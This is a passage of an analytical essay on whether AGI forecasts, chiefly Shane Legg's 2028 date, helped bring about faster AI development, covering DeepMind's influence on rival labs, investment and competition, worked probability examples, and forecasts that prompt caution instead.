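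It is harder to say how AI would have developed without DeepMind. DeepMind showed that reinforcement learning could work on difficult problems, and Hodson reports that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 came a decade before experts had expected. Hassabis thinks the match led many others to believe that such systems were ready to grow. But researchers elsewhere produced the work that led most directly to today's language models. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

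When Patel asked Legg where AI would have been without DeepMind, he answered, "Maybe we've sped things up a bit." He pointed out that DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that did a lot to attract investment, and that researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has had it too. Legg isn't a neutral judge, because a founder might like to claim more credit, but someone who has worried about the dangers of AGI for decades might prefer to think that he hasn't hastened it much.

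DeepMind's largest effect may have come through its rivals. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to get AGI first. OpenAI made GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Amodei and six colleagues left it in 2020 to start Anthropic. If none of this would have happened without DeepMind, Legg's decision in 2003 had enormous consequences. But Altman, Musk and Sutskever were already interested in AI and could have started a similar laboratory for other reasons.

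The uncertainty at each step reduces the delay we should expect if Legg had never made his forecast. Suppose there was a 50% chance that DeepMind wouldn't have existed without the forecast, and that its absence would have delayed AGI by one year. Suppose also that without DeepMind there was a 50% chance of no OpenAI, which would have added another two years. The expected delay is then 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 2), or one year. These numbers are guesses, but doubling both delays would still give only two years, much less than the decades between Legg's date and many experts' forecasts.

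### Games, the internet and chatbots

Several of the main causes of progress had nothing to do with anyone's date. Hinton certainly wasn't working to a deadline of 2028 when he, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky trained the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They used two graphics cards that Nvidia sold for video games, and gamers had paid for the development of those cards. The pictures came from the internet, and researchers led by Fei-Fei Li had paid online workers to label them.

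"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, which Google had a business reason to improve. Companies then trained transformers on text that people had put on the internet to inform, argue with or entertain each other.

ChatGPT brought in far more money than any forecast had. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby says OpenAI rushed its release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within two months. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for caution "crumbled" once consumers had embraced it, and a few months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." Google was responding to a successful competitor, and would have had to even if everyone there had expected AGI in 2100.

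Revenue gave investors another reason to pay for larger models. By April 2025 Anthropic was on track to earn $2 billion a year, twice the rate of four months earlier. Hemant Taneja, whose firm had just invested in the company, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had never written so large a cheque "with this much uncertainty", so he doesn't seem to have been relying on a predicted date.

A date and plenty of money were not enough for some earlier projects. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year programme to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and converse. It spent more than $400 million and ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his proposal, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about a billion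 euros. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Funders believed these dates, but the technology wasn't ready. DeepMind's founders also had a date, but by luck or good judgement they started just before graphics chips and large data sets made neural networks work.

### Does a near date bring in money?

Forecasts do accompany some recent spending. At the White House in January 2025, Son promised to start investing $100 billion immediately, with a goal of $500 billion within four years. In the same speech, he said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" (WBUR, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that such predictions from company heads were helping to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and the electricity to run them. It quoted Amodei's remark that AGI could come as early as 2026.

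These dates were mostly the speakers' own. Amodei's was three years earlier than Kurzweil's, and Son didn't give a year in that passage. Both men were also looking at systems that already worked. Amodei told Patel that the technology had improved about as fast as he expected, to within a year or two, and described its progress from the level of a clever school pupil to that of someone with a doctorate. A forecast based on that progress would have been much the same if Kurzweil had never published his.

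The need for money can also produce early dates. Fortune notes that many researchers regard the company heads' predictions as marketing. A company that needs billions of dollars has a reason to tell investors that AGI is close, so early dates and high spending would appear together even if the dates didn't cause the spending. To show that a date did cause it, we would need someone who believed the date before they had anything to sell, which is true of Legg but not of today's company heads.

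Son's history shows that believing in the singularity doesn't necessarily lead to spending on AGI. ZME Science quotes him telling an earnings briefing that the singularity was "inevitable" while he was raising money for his Vision Fund, including $25 billion from SoftBank and $45 billion from Saudi Arabia. The fund put large amounts into the taxi company Uber and the office company WeWork. In 2019 it sold its stake in Nvidia, whose chips later trained most of the leading AI models. Son had the right general idea, but for years very little of his money brought AGI any closer.

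### Why it can't fix the year

Early forecasts could bring AGI closer without making Legg's date of 2028 correct. Suppose people who act on the forecasts bring it three years closer. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2031, it arrives in 2028 and Legg looks right. If it would have arrived in 2040, it arrives in 2037 and his forecast still looks much too early. If it would have arrived in 2028 anyway, it arrives in 2025 and his forecast was too late.

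For a predicted date to determine the year human-level AI arrives, people would have to work harder when they fell behind schedule and ease off when they got ahead. Chip companies had some reason to do both, since a company that was ready early still had to wait for its suppliers. But even they couldn't keep to their schedule forever. Intel's 10-nanometre chips reached large-scale production around three years late, and the industry's last international roadmap came out in 2016.

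No AI company would hold back a system in 2027 because Legg had said 2028. Speaking at Stanford, Hassabis called the industry "the most ferocious competitive environment", and a company that gets ahead in it will try to stay ahead. If the dates have any effect, they make early arrival more likely, including arrival before the forecast year.

Self-fulfilment could therefore explain why AGI is coming somewhat sooner than it otherwise would, but not why Kurzweil's 2029 should prove more accurate than Yudkowsky's 2021, which also inspired people to work on AI.

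### How much credit should the forecaster get?

Legg is partly in the position of someone who predicts that a town will have a new bridge by 2030, then raises the money and builds it. People will admire that person more for building the bridge than for predicting it. If AGI arrives in 2028 because of DeepMind's work, Legg will deserve credit for helping to build it, but the accuracy of his date will be weaker evidence of how well he understood the world in 1999.

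If Legg's forecast helped to bring AGI about, its arrival by 2028 would be weaker evidence that his reasoning was sound. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then if his reasoning was sound and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Its arrival would favour sound reasoning by a likelihood ratio of five to one. If people acting on his forecast raised those chances to 55% and 20%, the ratio would fall to 2.75, because the chance of a badly reasoned forecast coming true would double while the chance for a sound one would barely rise. If the forecast had only a small effect on events, as the evidence suggests, the ratio would stay closer to five.

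Legg also deserves credit for anything he correctly predicted about other people's behaviour. He described to Patel a feedback between computing, algorithms and investment. That is a prediction about incentives, and it could come true among people who had never heard of him. ChatGPT's success and the spending that followed fit it well, though the investment had already begun by the time of that interview.

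Kurzweil's case is simpler because he didn't found an AGI laboratory, and other people developed the systems that have made 2029 look plausible. He inspired some of them, but Amodei changed careers because of results, and Legg chose an earlier date. Self-fulfilment therefore takes little away from any credit Kurzweil is due. Vinge's date had even less effect, since the people he inspired seem to have remembered his idea but not his range of years.

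### When a near date causes delay

Merton also described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. If governments and companies believed a forecast of AGI in 2028, they could be alarmed enough to slow development, and AGI would arrive later.

Legg's forecast has motivated safety research as well as faster development. DeepMind had a safety group from its early years, and in 2023 he told TIME that there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as intended. He was treating the year as a deadline for safety. If the safety work isn't finished in time, someone who takes both the forecast and the deadline seriously has a strong argument for delaying AGI.

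Concern about safety has already caused short delays. In February 2025 Anthropic's staff feared that a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people to make biological weapons. They offered to finish testing it in 72 hours without sleep, but Amodei told them to take longer. The tests took almost a week, which slightly delayed the model's release. Amodei called even this delay "painful" because of the competition. But the company was responding to a specific danger, and the delay would have made sense whatever date was forecast for human-level AI.

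By 2026 people in the industry were citing how close they thought AGI was as a reason for restraint. At Stanford in June, Hassabis said that in ten years people would realize they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". He also warned of a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and called for regulation that could keep up with them. In November the AI Futures Project gave its forecasts for 2027 on the assumption that nobody deliberately slowed development, which suggests that its forecasters thought a slowdown was possible.

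So far, though, alarm has probably sped AI up more than it has slowed it down. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and OpenAI became Google's strongest competitor. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they wanted a more responsible company, and it became a serious rival to both. A near date strengthens this reaction, because people who expect AGI in two years rather than thirty may decide that they can't wait for governments to agree on rules and can influence AGI only by helping to build it.

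A government could still have a much larger effect than a worried founder. If the United States and China stopped companies from training more powerful models for two years from 2027, Legg's forecast would almost certainly fail, even if researchers could otherwise have built minimal AGI by the end of 2028. His 2011 answer, however, assumed favourable political development, so it arguably didn't cover such a halt.
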